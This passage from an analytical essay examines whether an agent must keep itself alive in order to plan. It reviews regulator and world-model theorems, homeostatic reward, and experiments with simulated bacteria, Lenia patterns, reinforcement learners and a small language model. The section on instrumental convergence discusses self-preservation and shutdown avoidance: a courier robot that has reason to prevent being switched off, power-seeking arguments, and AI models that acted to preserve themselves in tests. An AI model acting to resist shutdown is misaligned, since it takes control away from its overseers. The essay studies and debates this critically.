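The remaining argument appeals to survival. Where agents persist only through their own efforts, those that protect themselves will tend to be the ones that remain. But people keep software running because it is useful to them, and they copy the versions that work best. This selects directly for good planning, whether or not the planner does anything to preserve itself. The argument is more persuasive for a machine that has to work for months where nobody can repair it, such as a probe on a distant planet. A system that monitored its own memory and power supply would have a clear advantage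 there over one that did not. This supports the facilitation reading for one kind of environment, though the advantage might come only from lasting longer, not from planning better.

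## What mathematical results say about regulation, planning and survival

Suppose a theorem shows that every successful regulator or planner must have some feature. If self-maintenance is neither among the theorem's assumptions nor part of that feature, the theorem doesn't support the developmental reading. It doesn't refute that reading either, because a system might need other things that the theorem doesn't cover.

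### Regulation and models

The oldest result is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). It concerns a regulator R, a system S that R has to cope with, and an outcome Z that depends on both. For a thermostat, S could be the outside temperature, R the level of heating and Z the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby define successful regulation as keeping the entropy of Z as low as possible. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the outcomes, and it is zero when one outcome is certain.

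To prove the theorem, suppose that in one state of the system the regulator sometimes produces outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall, so it is not optimal. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives an example with three equally likely system states, in which such a regulator yields one outcome five times in six and another once in six, an entropy of about 0.65 bits. Always producing the more common outcome lowers the entropy to zero. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome for each state of the system. If it also avoids random choices that don't affect the outcome, the state of the system determines its response. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its responses are a mapping of the system's states.

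"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" mentions survival in its commentary but not in its proof. Conant and Ashby describe the brain as a regulator for its owner's survival, and infer that it must learn by forming models of its environment. The proof refers only to the entropy of outcomes, which can be low even when the outcomes are bad. By this standard, a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit is a good regulator, and so is a device that reliably destroys itself.

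The theorem also proves less about models than the paper's title suggests. A mapping that counts as a model may assign the same response to every state, in which case the regulator's behaviour carries no information about the system. The proof assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state, so a regulator that merely copied its input would count as a model.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, repaired both faults by considering a regulator that receives information in two batches. The regulator keeps a summary of the first batch, and the second batch specifies which of many possible tasks it faces. It must act optimally while storing as little as possible. The tasks must also be varied enough that any difference in what the first batch implies about the system would matter for at least one of them. Under these conditions, the summary must contain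 exactly the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the system's states after seeing the first batch. A clerk who takes notes to answer unknown questions later is in roughly this position. The proof does not require the regulator's survival to depend on how well it performs the tasks.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, come closer to the biological case, because their theorem covers a body that regulates itself as well as a device that regulates a room. An observer decides which pairs of agent and environment states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good pairs that the combined system never leaves once it is inside. The observer can then ascribe to an agent in internal state x the belief that the environment is in one of the states that the set pairs with x. Virgo and colleagues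 prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new input.

This theorem allows self-maintenance as a goal but doesn't require it. Virgo and colleagues suggest that a follower of autopoietic theory might count as good every state in which the system still exists. An engineer might instead choose a temperature range for an office, and the proof would be the same. The resulting model can also be trivial. A doorstop holding a door open qualifies as a good regulator with one belief that never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs would change with every clue. A defender of the biological view can fairly object that a list of good states doesn't describe a network that makes its own parts. Virgo and colleagues agree that living things maintain more than a set of variables, and they leave the mathematics of autopoiesis to others.

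### What multi-step goals require

A regulator can often succeed by reacting to the present state, so we can learn little about planning from theorems about regulation. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what an agent must know to reach goals that take several steps. The environment has a finite number of states, and an action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability P. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be either to carry out a series of repairs in order or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

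Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allow a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the probability that the best possible agent would achieve. They prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent chooses between goals can work out an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

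If a transition happens half the time (P = 0.5), the error is at most about 0.07 for a perfect agent with goals of depth 101. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the bound rises to about 0.22, but it falls back to about 0.07 at depth 1,001. Even a rather unreliable agent must therefore contain an accurate model if its goals are deep enough.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Both require it to return to state *s* and try action *a* 100 times, but the first is met if *s′* follows at most *r* times and the second if *s′* follows more than *r* times. As *r* increases, the first goal becomes easier and the second harder. If the true probability of *s′* is 0.3, a perfect agent will switch from the second goal to the first when *r* reaches about 30, so an observer can work out the probability from the switching point. A less reliable agent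 may switch too early or too late, which leaves a range of possible values.

This proof does not refer to a body, an energy supply or survival. In the theorem, an agent needs a world model because its goals extend over multiple steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only goals for the very next step, even perfect behaviour reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the result it wants, but not how likely that result is. This exemption matters for the developmental reading because an organism could in principle keep itself alive through a series of good immediate responses.

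However, the theorem doesn't apply directly to mortal agents, so neither side can cite it as a result about organisms. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions, but a dead agent can't return to life. The proof depends on this assumption because the agent has to return to the same state as often as the goal requires. Richens and colleagues speculate that, during evolution, a risk of death may have forced animals to succeed without repeated attempts, and so to acquire world models. In this account, the pressure comes from the need to succeed on the first try, which can also arise without a risk of death, as in an exam or a job.

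Later work removes several other assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they observe only in part, provided that δ is below one half. For agents that choose deterministically, Cifuentes also shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*. Cifuentes still assumes that every state is reachable. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes only that the agent performs well on average over a family of prediction tasks, and still finds that its memory must keep the distinctions that the predictions depend on.

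These results concern what an agent's behaviour encodes, and Richens and colleagues add that the agent may not use the encoded model to plan. Cifuentes gives the example of an agent that cannot see where it is but can achieve the goals in the proof by working out at the start which alternative is more likely and then moving at random. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might fail if goals had to be reached quickly, because moving at random would no longer be good enough.

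A proof that agents need world models does not show how agents can acquire them, but the experiments of Richens and colleagues give a small example. They trained agents on records of random behaviour in artificial environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on longer records could handle goals with more steps, and the average error of the world models extracted from the agents shrank roughly as 1/√*n*, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. No state in these environments was fatal, so competence at goals with many steps developed from data alone, without any earlier self-maintenance. A defender of the developmental reading can correctly reply that a world of 20 states is hardly open-ended, but the defender must then explain what changes as the world gets larger.

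### Homeostatic reward

In these theorems someone else hands the agent its goals. One might suspect that an agent whose goals came from its own bodily needs would be a different kind of learner. Keramati and Gutkin made it possible to check this by defining reward in terms of the body. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, set out the theory. The agent has internal variables such as temperature, hydration and energy, and each has a set point, the value that is best for the body. The drive D is the distance between the present internal state and the set points:

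D_t = ( Σ_i |h_i* − h_{i,t}|^p )^{1/q}

Here h_{i,t} is the value of variable *i* at time *t*, h_i* is its set point, and *p* and *q* are constants. If both are 2, D is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for a step is the fall in drive:

r_t = D_t − D_{t+1}

If an animal is four units short of food and eats two units, D falls from 4 to 2 and the reward is 2. If it eats the same meal when it is already at its set point, D rises from 0 to 2 and the reward is −2. The value of food therefore depends on need, whereas a fixed reward for eating would be the same in both cases.

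If each step of delay shrinks a reward by a discount factor γ, which is below 1, the sum that the agent tries to maximize is

Σ γ^t r_t = Σ γ^t D_t − Σ γ^t D_{t+1}

where *t* runs from 0 upward without end. Taking the first term out of the first sum leaves

Σ γ^t D_t = D_0 + γ Σ γ^t D_{t+1}

and substituting this gives

Σ γ^t r_t = D_0 − (1 − γ) Σ γ^t D_{t+1}

Because the agent cannot change its initial drive, D_0, and (1 − γ) is a positive constant, maximizing discounted reward is the same as minimizing the discounted sum of future deviations from the set points. For example, let γ be 0.9 and let the drive go from 4 to 2 to 0 and stay there. The rewards are 2 and 2, with a discounted sum of 2 + 1.8 = 3.8, and the formula gives 4 − 0.1 × 2 = 3.8. If the agent waits one step before eating, the sum falls to 3.42.

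The result requires future rewards to be discounted. Without discounting (γ = 1), the rewards over T steps add up to D_0 − D_T because the intermediate terms cancel. An agent that starved for a week before eating would then score as well as one that ate at once, if both ended in the same condition.

A homeostatic agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner with a particular reward. Yoshida and colleagues note that any learning algorithm can use this reward. The agent still has to learn what its actions lead to, and the discount factor still determines how much distant consequences count. A reward that refers to a body doesn't make this learning easier or extend how far ahead the agent looks.

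Precariousness doesn't affect the equivalence either. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* that the internal state in the original theory changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that has reached its set points can rest for ever. They let the internal state drift continuously, which forces the agent to keep acting, and found that the theoretical results still held. Experiments are needed to show whether agents trained this way learn better or more robust behaviour.

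### A foraging example

A small example separates the effect of having something to lose from the effect of looking ahead. An agent has 10 units of energy, loses 1 unit per step and dies when it has none left. Food A lies 3 steps to the left and gives 3 units. Food B lies 9 steps to the right and gives 40. Each source feeds the agent only once. The agent compares the plans that fit within its lookahead and chooses the one that leaves it with the most energy.

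| Step | Energy if it goes to A | Energy if it goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 (7 left, plus 3) | 7 |
| 9 | 4 | 41 (1 left, plus 40) |
| 13 | 0, and the agent dies | 37 |

An agent that looks 5 steps ahead expects to have 8 units if it goes to A and 5 if it doesn't, so it goes to A. It arrives with its energy back at 10, but B is now 12 steps away. Even if it turns round at once, it dies at step 13, two steps short of B. An agent that looks 9 steps ahead compares 4 units with 41, goes to B and lives. A lookahead of 8 steps is too short, because the agent reaches the food at B on the ninth step. If the agent instead discounts future food by a factor of γ per step, and counts only the food it receives, it prefers B when 40γ⁹ is greater than 3γ³, which requires γ to be above about 0.65.

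The same calculation applies if a delivery budget replaces energy. A courier robot starts with 10 credits and spends 1 per step. Depot A, 3 steps to the left, adds 3 credits, and depot B, 9 steps to the right, adds 40. When the credits run out, the dispatcher cancels the job and the robot goes on to another one unharmed. Every number in the table stays the same, so a robot that looks 5 steps ahead loses the job at step 13 and one that looks 9 steps ahead keeps it. The required lookahead is the same whether an empty budget ends the agent or only the job, because it depends on the distances and the size of the budget.

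Both foragers had the same amount at stake, since both would die without food, but this did not lengthen the shorter lookahead. Natural selection could favour foragers that look further ahead over many generations, but a developer who kept only the couriers that finished their jobs would select for the same ability.

Regulating the body does not guarantee far-sighted choices either. Suppose the forager receives homeostatic reward with a set point of 10 units, and its drive, the distance from that set point, stays at 10 after death, as though its energy remained at zero. Reaching B puts it 31 units above the set point. Over the first 50 steps its drive adds up to 587 if it goes to B and 428 if it goes to A, and by step 50 it is dead either way. Discounting increases the advantage of A, because B's large deviations come before its benefit. The homeostatic agent therefore chooses A and starves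 at step 13, however far ahead it plans. A designer can prevent this by raising the set point or adding a penalty for death, but then the concern for survival comes from the designer.

### What a defender can reply

The example does not affect the argument from norms. A defender can accept that the forager and the courier need the same lookahead, and still hold that only the forager fails by a standard of its own. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that computation is enough for a mind, responds to the good regulator theorem in a similar way. It grants that regulation requires internal models, but objects that the theorem does not address what kind of physical organization must contain the model for there to be genuine agency. This position is consistent and belongs to the definitional reading.

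The example does not answer the developmental reading, because its agent already knows where the food is and what it is worth. Real agents have to discover such things, and perhaps only an agent that can die has enough reason to learn what its world is like. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue for something close to this in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They call an agent mortal if it can enter states from which it can never act again and from which nobody will reset it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment usually resets after a failure.

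Christov-Moore and colleagues base their argument on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence the variety of its future states. A dead agent has zero empowerment, since whatever it does leads to the same state. An agent that wants to last should therefore keep its options open, avoiding death and anything that gradually narrows what it can do. They reason that to do this over long periods in a changing world, it must learn how the world works in general, not just a habit that suits one task.

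This argument is not a theorem, and it assumes a long horizon. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that maximizing empowerment over a short period generally leads to different actions from maximizing it over a long one. A mortal agent with a short horizon will take food A. Their reasoning also applies to losses other than death. The courier that runs out of credits permanently loses the options that the job gave it, so it has the same reason to learn which routes lead to that loss. Mortality may well put useful and varied pressure on an agent to learn, because many different things can kill it. That would support the facilitation reading, but it would not make mortality a requirement.

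### Information that matters for survival

Some information helps a system to persist and some makes no difference to it. In 2018 Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed a way to measure the first kind, which they called semantic information. One starts with the correlations between a system and its environment, such as a match between an animal's memory and the actual location of food. One then imagines scrambling those correlations while leaving the system and the environment otherwise as they were, and compares how well the system persists in the two cases. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure persistence, or viability, by the negative entropy of the system's state at a later time:

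V = −H(X_τ)

where X_τ is the state of the system at time τ. Viability is high when the system stays within a narrow range of states and low when it has dispersed. The value of the information is the viability with the correlations intact minus the viability after scrambling. The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount of correlation that would preserve the original viability, so it leaves out any information that the system could lose at no cost to its persistence.

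Suppose a forager has 10 units of energy and knows that food is 9 steps away. Its memory correctly records whether the food is to the left or the right. The forager's chance of being alive at step 13, a simple stand-in for viability, is 1 with the memory intact. If the memory is scrambled, the forager goes the wrong way half the time, so the chance falls to one half. The memory holds one bit, and all of it matters for survival. A stone also persists, but scrambling its correlations with its surroundings would not shorten its existence, so it has no semantic information.

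For the courier robot, the same bit decides whether the job succeeds, but it has no value by this measure because the robot continues to exist either way. The measure defines precisely how information can matter to a system's own continuation, which is useful for building a theory of meaning on self-maintenance. It does not imply that a system can plan only with information of that kind, since the courier uses its memory exactly as the forager does, to choose a direction by predicting where it leads.

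### Survival as a means

On the reverse-order reading, planning explains self-preservation. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different final goals will find some of the same things useful, such as resources and power, and will therefore tend to pursue them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, and continued existence is an obvious candidate for one of these shared goals.

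Suppose the dispatcher plans to switch the courier robot off at step 6. The robot would reach depot A at step 3, before the shutdown, but the shutdown would stop it before it reached depot B. A robot that looks far enough ahead to prefer B therefore has a reason to prevent the shutdown that a short-sighted one lacks, although no one gave either robot a desire to survive.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the argument mathematically in 2021. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), they treat power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future, and aim to show that, in a certain sense, most reward functions favour keeping options open. For example, suppose an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is being switched off, and it can reach the other three only by staying on. If each state is equally likely to be the one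 the agent values most, staying on is the better choice in three cases out of four. With 99 states besides being switched off, it is better in 99 cases out of 100.

The count depends on treating all goals as equally likely, but neither training nor design selects goals that way. An engineer can build a machine whose aim is to finish a job and then switch itself off. The count also assumes an agent that already has goals and can foresee the results of its actions. Self-preservation is therefore a conclusion of the argument, whereas the developmental reading needs it as an assumption. But because the argument starts with a capable agent, it cannot show how such an agent came to plan.

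Thorstad, drawing a distinction that J. Dmitri Gallow also makes, objects that arguments for instrumental convergence conflate two claims. The first is that certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve any of a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one. Thorstad, for example, has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Thorstad also notes that many versions of the argument assume that artificial agents have goals and optimize for them, which may not describe real systems well.

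Thorstad mainly targets a much stronger claim, that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The reverse-order reading requires only that planners tend to protect themselves when it helps, so it could hold even if that stronger claim fails. But showing that self-preservation is useful to a planner does not show that the planner will pursue it. In some tests AI models have acted to preserve themselves or their values, and Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, takes this as evidence that self-preservation arises as a sub-goal of other aims. However, a courier that also cared about following the dispatcher's instructions could foresee that a shutdown would ruin its delivery and accept the shutdown anyway. How often planning leads to self-preservation therefore depends on what else the planner values, so mathematics alone cannot settle the question.

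## Experiments with artificial systems that must keep themselves going

Researchers have built artificial systems that run down, fall apart or lose the ability to learn unless they act to prevent it. Experimenters can use these systems to see what develops once a system has to maintain itself. But a system can survive for a long time by reacting well to present conditions, so survival alone is not evidence of planning. The choice of comparison condition also matters, because a survival need usually brings extra information about the system's own state, and that information could improve behaviour even if the system were in no danger of failing.

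### Simulated bacteria that steer by their metabolism

Many bacteria swim in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point them in a random new direction. *E. coli* tumbles less when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, which carries it toward the source. In the 1960s the biologist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals it cannot digest and ignores some that it can. Most biologists concluded that metabolism builds the cell's sensors and motors but does not influence where the cell goes from moment to moment, though later work found species in which it does.

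*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) simulates a bacterium with no sensors. Inside it, food and an energy source react to make a catalyst that speeds up the same reaction. The catalyst decays, so the reaction dies out without fresh supplies. The more catalyst the bacterium contains, the more likely it is to tumble, or turn at random, so it stays almost in place when well fed and keeps wandering when it isn't. In ten runs with 100 bacteria each, the bacteria gathered where food was most concentrated.

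The experimenters used that first experiment as the control for a second, in which they also spread another food evenly through the world. The bacteria could now feed anywhere and no longer gathered at the original source. In other experiments, a chemical that blocked the digestion of one food ended the bacteria's attraction to only that food, and a poison drove them away. When two foods and a poison were present, the bacteria settled where the combination let their metabolism run well.

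These simulated bacteria do what is good for them by their own chemistry, as the argument from norms requires, but the experiments measured only where they ended up. In one experiment, food on the right side of the simulated world was useless to a bacterium until it had absorbed another ingredient, which was available only on the left. The bacteria came across this ingredient by chance while wandering, whereas a planner would have fetched it in order to use the food. They began to stay near the food only after absorbing the ingredient.

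Self-production is also less important to the behaviour than the design suggests. Egbert and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler reaction, without the self-sustaining loop, could have produced much of what they saw. The link between an internal chemical and tumbling steers the bacterium, and the modellers supplied that link, along with the membrane and the means of swimming.

*Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Egbert, 2013) compares metabolic control with ordinary sensing. In its model, a cell dies if its store of metabolic products runs out and bursts if the store grows too large. One version steers by the concentration of food outside the cell, another by the size of the store, and a third by whether the store is growing or shrinking. The fourth responds to that change when the store is low and to the food outside when the store is high. Egbert tuned each version to survive as well as it could,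 then started it from many combinations of food concentration and store size.

The cell that sensed food survived from more starting points than the cell that sensed its own store. The cell that followed the trend did better than both, though it often came to rest close to death. The cell that switched between methods did best.

A nearly starved cell in rich surroundings dies if it steers by food alone. It moves away because the concentration is above its fixed target, although a short spell of still richer food would have saved it. The cell also dies if it steers by its store alone. It keeps seeking more food until the store is large enough, but by then there is so much food around it that it cannot stop growing and bursts. This second cell's survival is at stake and it has full information about its own condition, but it dies because it does not predict where its growth is heading. Following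 the trend helps because a trend is a crude forecast, though the cell still does not compare possible courses of action.

Egbert also points out that sensing the outside world directly has an advantage, because a trace of food too faint to affect metabolism may still show where to find more. Planning depends on responding to things that do not yet affect the body, so behaviour driven by metabolism alone looks like a poor starting point for it. However, Egbert varied what guided the cell's behaviour while giving every version the same metabolism to maintain, so the study did not compare cells that had to maintain themselves with cells that didn't.

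### Habits that sustain themselves

Barandiaran and Almendros allow that agency can be based on self-sustaining habits instead of metabolism, which raises the question of whether a program could have such habits. In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) had already modelled a habit as a pattern that maintains itself much as a living process does, with each performance making the next more likely. In *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network*, Woolford and Egbert (2022) used several linked patterns of this kind to control a simulated robot.

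The robot has seven distance sensors and slides left or right while circles and diamonds fall toward it one at a time. It must catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. The controller has five units, each of which stores past sequences of sensing and moving and tends to repeat them. Only one unit is active at a time, and it hands over control when the sensors reach a specified state. The controller strengthens the movements that led up to the next unit if that unit then runs as it usually does, and suppresses them if the usual sequence breaks down.

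At first the robot moved at random. Over 64 runs, it caught 37 percent of the first 20 circles and avoided 76 percent of the first 20 diamonds, since missing an object is easier than hitting one. It caught 97 percent of the last 20 circles and avoided 99 percent of the last 20 diamonds. Most of the improvement came within the first 200 objects of each shape.

The robot received no score for correct responses, but the designers chose the links between the units and arranged the world so that those links would hold only if the robot did the task. The next object appeared 100 units above the floor after a correct response and 300 units up after a mistake. The greater height was beyond the usual range of the sensors, so a mistake interrupted the normal sequence. The robot discovered the necessary movements by itself, but the standard of success came from the designers, who built it into the network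 and the world.

This result weakens the claim that no program could have self-sustaining habits, though a critic can reply that the robot only preserved an organization that other people had designed. It is little evidence about planning, because the controller repeats what worked before and evaluates a movement by what happened one link later. It also doesn't show that self-maintaining habits are necessary even for telling shapes apart, because Randall Beer had solved essentially the same task in 1996 by evolving neural networks selected by an external score.

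### Moving patterns on a grid

Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, started without the ready-made body that the two previous models had. They used Lenia, a cellular automaton in which every cell on a grid holds a value between 0 and 1 and updates it from nearby cells by the same rule. Under some rules, compact patterns form and glide across the grid. They move by growing at the front and dying away at the back, so each pattern lasts only as long as growth and loss stay in balance. A collision can make a pattern vanish or spread without limit.

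To find robust patterns, Hamon and colleagues used a program that generates a series of target positions on the grid. For each target, it adjusts the rule and the starting pattern until the pattern arrives there after 50 steps. Later targets are farther away and lie among randomly placed obstacles. The researchers compared this method with random search, repeating each ten times with the same total of about 117,000 simulations.

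The guided search saved 1,600 settings, of which 486 produced a moving pattern that held together. Random search found 30 such patterns. Hamon and colleagues then tested each pattern in 50 worlds with 24 obstacles, for 2,000 steps each. The guided search produced 261 patterns that survived more than 95 percent of these tests, and random search produced 20. The best patterns also withstood noise and changes in size that were absent from training, but fast-moving obstacles often destroyed them. A further comparison showed that training with obstacles, not just distant targets, had made the patterns robust.

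Hamon and colleagues adopt the enactive position that a system must constitute and maintain itself before any agency can emerge. This is true by construction in their world, because there is nothing to move or sense until a pattern holds itself together. The same reasoning does not apply to a robot whose metal body lasts whether or not it acts. Staying whole was also partly a means to an external goal, because training selected patterns for reaching a place set by the program. It penalized collapse and explosion because those are the usual ways to fail.

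The tests measured survival and speed. A pattern can detect an obstacle only when the obstacle deforms it, so it cannot anticipate one. Hamon and colleagues suggested that a need for food, or for a memory that helps to predict disturbances, might produce more advanced behaviour. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) takes one step in this direction with a version of Lenia that conserves mass, so a pattern can no longer grow without taking in existing mass.

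### Learning agents with needs

Reinforcement learners are better candidates for planning because they can learn to value an action for results that come much later. Deep homeostatic reinforcement learning combines neural networks with the drive-based reward that Yoshida and colleagues set out. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) used it to study sharing in a simulation based on experiments with capuchin monkeys.

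One agent, the possessor, has food, and its partner has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, high energy has a one-in-ten chance of falling to low, where it stays until the agent eats. The possessor can eat the food or pass it to its partner. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps, the run ends and the world resets.

Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor, with 20 training runs each. A possessor that had only its own needs almost never passed food, and its runs stayed short. Letting it observe its partner's energy changed little. When the experimenters instead added half of the partner's drive to its own, it passed food often and the runs became long. A possessor that had the shared drive and could also observe its partner's energy passed food mainly when its partner needed it.

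Although the selfish possessor has a bodily need, it let the runs end so early because its reward gives it no reason to prolong its own existence. It can keep its energy high by eating at every step. Its drive then stops changing, so it receives no further reward or penalty whether or not the run continues.

A second simulation came closer to testing planning. The possessor had to fetch food from one end of a five-position corridor and could then carry it to its partner at the other end. Starting from the partner, a delivery takes at least ten actions: four steps out, picking up the food, four steps back and handing it over. Here too, the possessor did not learn to deliver food unless its partner's needs affected its own. A homeostatic reward can therefore support a sequence of dependent steps. But a network can learn such a sequence by trial and error as a fixed routine, without predicting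 where it leads. Every version of the agent also had a homeostatic drive, so the experiment cannot show whether an agent rewarded simply for each delivery would have learned faster or slower.

In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) gave their agent a more demanding body. It had to keep two resources near their set points while also dealing with muscle fatigue and a need for sleep. The agent learned to regulate itself, but one of its actions was "go to the resource", so the designers had already combined the many steps of a journey into a single choice.

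### Agents that avoid surprise

Another line of work replaces bodily needs with a preference for order. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, drew on Friston's idea that living things persist by staying in states they expect. Their agent keeps a running estimate of how probable each state is, given the states it has seen so far in the current run. The reward for reaching a new state *s* is

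r = log p(s)

where p(s) is that estimated probability. A familiar state has a high probability and earns more than a surprising one. If the agent can expect a state with probability 0.5, for example, the reward is about −0.7, whereas for a probability of 0.01 it is about −4.6.

Such an agent could do well in a quiet world by staying where it is, so Berseth and colleagues chose worlds that become disordered unless the agent intervenes. In Tetris, blocks pile up at random unless the player clears them. In two scenes from the video game Doom, enemies throw fireballs. In a set of robot simulations, a humanoid has to avoid falling. Without any reward for these tasks, the agent learned to play Tetris, avoid damage in Doom and keep the humanoid upright.

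Berseth and colleagues trained the same kind of learner to play Tetris and Doom, rewarding it for low surprise, for novelty, or for success by the game's own measure. They ran each training six times and recorded deaths, cleared rows and damage. They found that adding the low-surprise reward to the game's own reward sped up learning much more than adding a novelty reward did.

This gives some support to the facilitation reading, but there is a simpler explanation for the faster learning. In Tetris, the game's own reward is −1 when the player loses and 0 otherwise, so a beginner gets very little guidance. The surprise reward gives feedback after every move. Any frequent signal that happened to favour a tidy board might have helped as much. The program also does not need a predictable board to continue existing, since after a defeat it begins another game.

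In one of the test worlds, enemies chase the agent through a house, and it can reach a safe room only through doors whose positions change from run to run. Looking for the doors exposes the agent to more surprise at first, but the safe room is much more predictable. The agent learned to escape, so its behaviour reflected more than the immediate reward. Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to accept short-term losses for any delayed reward, and the result does not show whether the agent compared possible routes in advance.

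### A network that depends on what it classifies

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) made a neural network's ability to learn depend on its own decisions. The network learns to recognize handwritten digits. Its learning rate, which determines how much the network changes after each example, represents a vital internal variable. "Ingesting" a digit from 0 to 4 lowers the learning rate, and ingesting one from 5 to 9 raises it.

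After every 100 images, the network goes through the following steps:

1. It guesses which digit it sees, and from this guess infers whether ingesting the digit would raise or lower its learning rate.
2. It simulates one version of itself with the changed rate and another with the present rate, and trains each on the images it has seen most recently.
3. It adopts the changed rate only if that version classifies those images more accurately.

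The experimenters then made the world unstable by swapping labels, so that, for instance, every image of a zero counted as a nine and vice versa. They compared the self-regulating network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate wandered at random, and ran each 20 times. With stable labels, the constant-rate network did best and the self-regulating network did slightly worse. The gap stayed small up to about 10 swaps in each pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one for every 100 images, the constant-rate network fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving.

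Man and colleagues attribute the benefit to vulnerability. But their network could also check which learning rate worked better on recent data, and the other two could not. A fairer comparison would use a network that tests a higher and a lower rate directly and keeps the better one, without having to ingest anything. If that network adapted equally well, the advantage would come from tuning the learning rate, not from vulnerability. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with established ways of adjusting learning rates, such as the widely used Adam algorithm.

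By the definition of planning used so far, the network plans, but only one step ahead. It chooses between two actions by simulating how each would affect its later accuracy. The programmers wrote this simulation into the procedure from the start, so the ability did not develop because the network was vulnerable, and the network needed it to regulate itself at all. The same code could choose between two settings for any other purpose. The experiment measured classification accuracy, so it supports at most a claim about robustness when the world changes.

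### The proposal for mortal agents

Christov-Moore and colleagues would regard most of these designs as only partly embodied. They call an agent sensitive to a part of its world if that part can change the agent's sensors, actuators or way of choosing actions. Ordinary reinforcement learners meet this condition to a small degree, since experience changes how they choose. A stronger case would be an agent that needs a resource to keep its eyesight sharp, or that can lose a limb. Damage would then make it harder for the agent to find what it needs for repair. Something similar happens in the network of Man and colleagues, where a poor choice of learning rate makes later mistakes more likely.

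The agents built by Yoshida and Man and by Berseth and colleagues are also not mortal in the sense of this proposal, because they restart after each failure. Christov-Moore and colleagues outline a way to study mortal agents with reinforcement learning, but no experiment has yet tested their prediction that such agents would learn how the world works in general.

Their proposal also faces a practical difficulty, because an agent that dies from its first serious mistake learns nothing from it. Agents must instead learn from near misses, from watching others or from inherited knowledge, and in the last two cases some of an agent's foresight comes from the experience of others. Resetting an agent after death avoids the difficulty, but then death is no longer permanent, and its permanence was supposed to matter.

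### Language models with an energy budget

Large language models allow a different kind of experiment, in which a researcher adds a survival need to a system that already has considerable abilities. Li did this in *Metabolic Self-Organization* (2026) with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Each token (a word or part of a word) that the model produced used up some of a limited energy budget. The amount depended on an estimate of free energy, which in Friston's theory roughly measures how badly a system's expectations fit what it encounters. In some conditions, the model's input also included a report on its energy.

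The model lasted about 20 steps without feedback and more than 31 with it. When Li removed the feedback, the model collapsed within 13 steps. The pattern of disturbances also mattered. The model survived an average of 20.5 steps when random disturbances changed gradually from one step to the next, but only 8.6 when each was independent of the last. Li concludes that "existential vulnerability" can catalyse agency.

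The main comparison does not support such a broad conclusion. The model had an energy budget both with and without feedback, so the comparison varied its information but not its vulnerability. A writer who can see how much of a word limit is left will also tend to make it last longer, even though reaching the limit only ends the article. To show that vulnerability matters, Li would have to give another model the same feedback about a budget that only ends a task when it runs out.

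Another of Li's results casts doubt on whether the model was managing its reserves. The slope of the free-energy estimate against remaining energy was 0.0043 without feedback but only 0.0004 with it, which Li describes as constant frugality. An animal that regulated its energy would normally become more careful as its reserves ran low. Constant saving could mean that the energy report simply led the model to write in a more economical style. Li measured how long the model survived and did not give it a problem that required planning.

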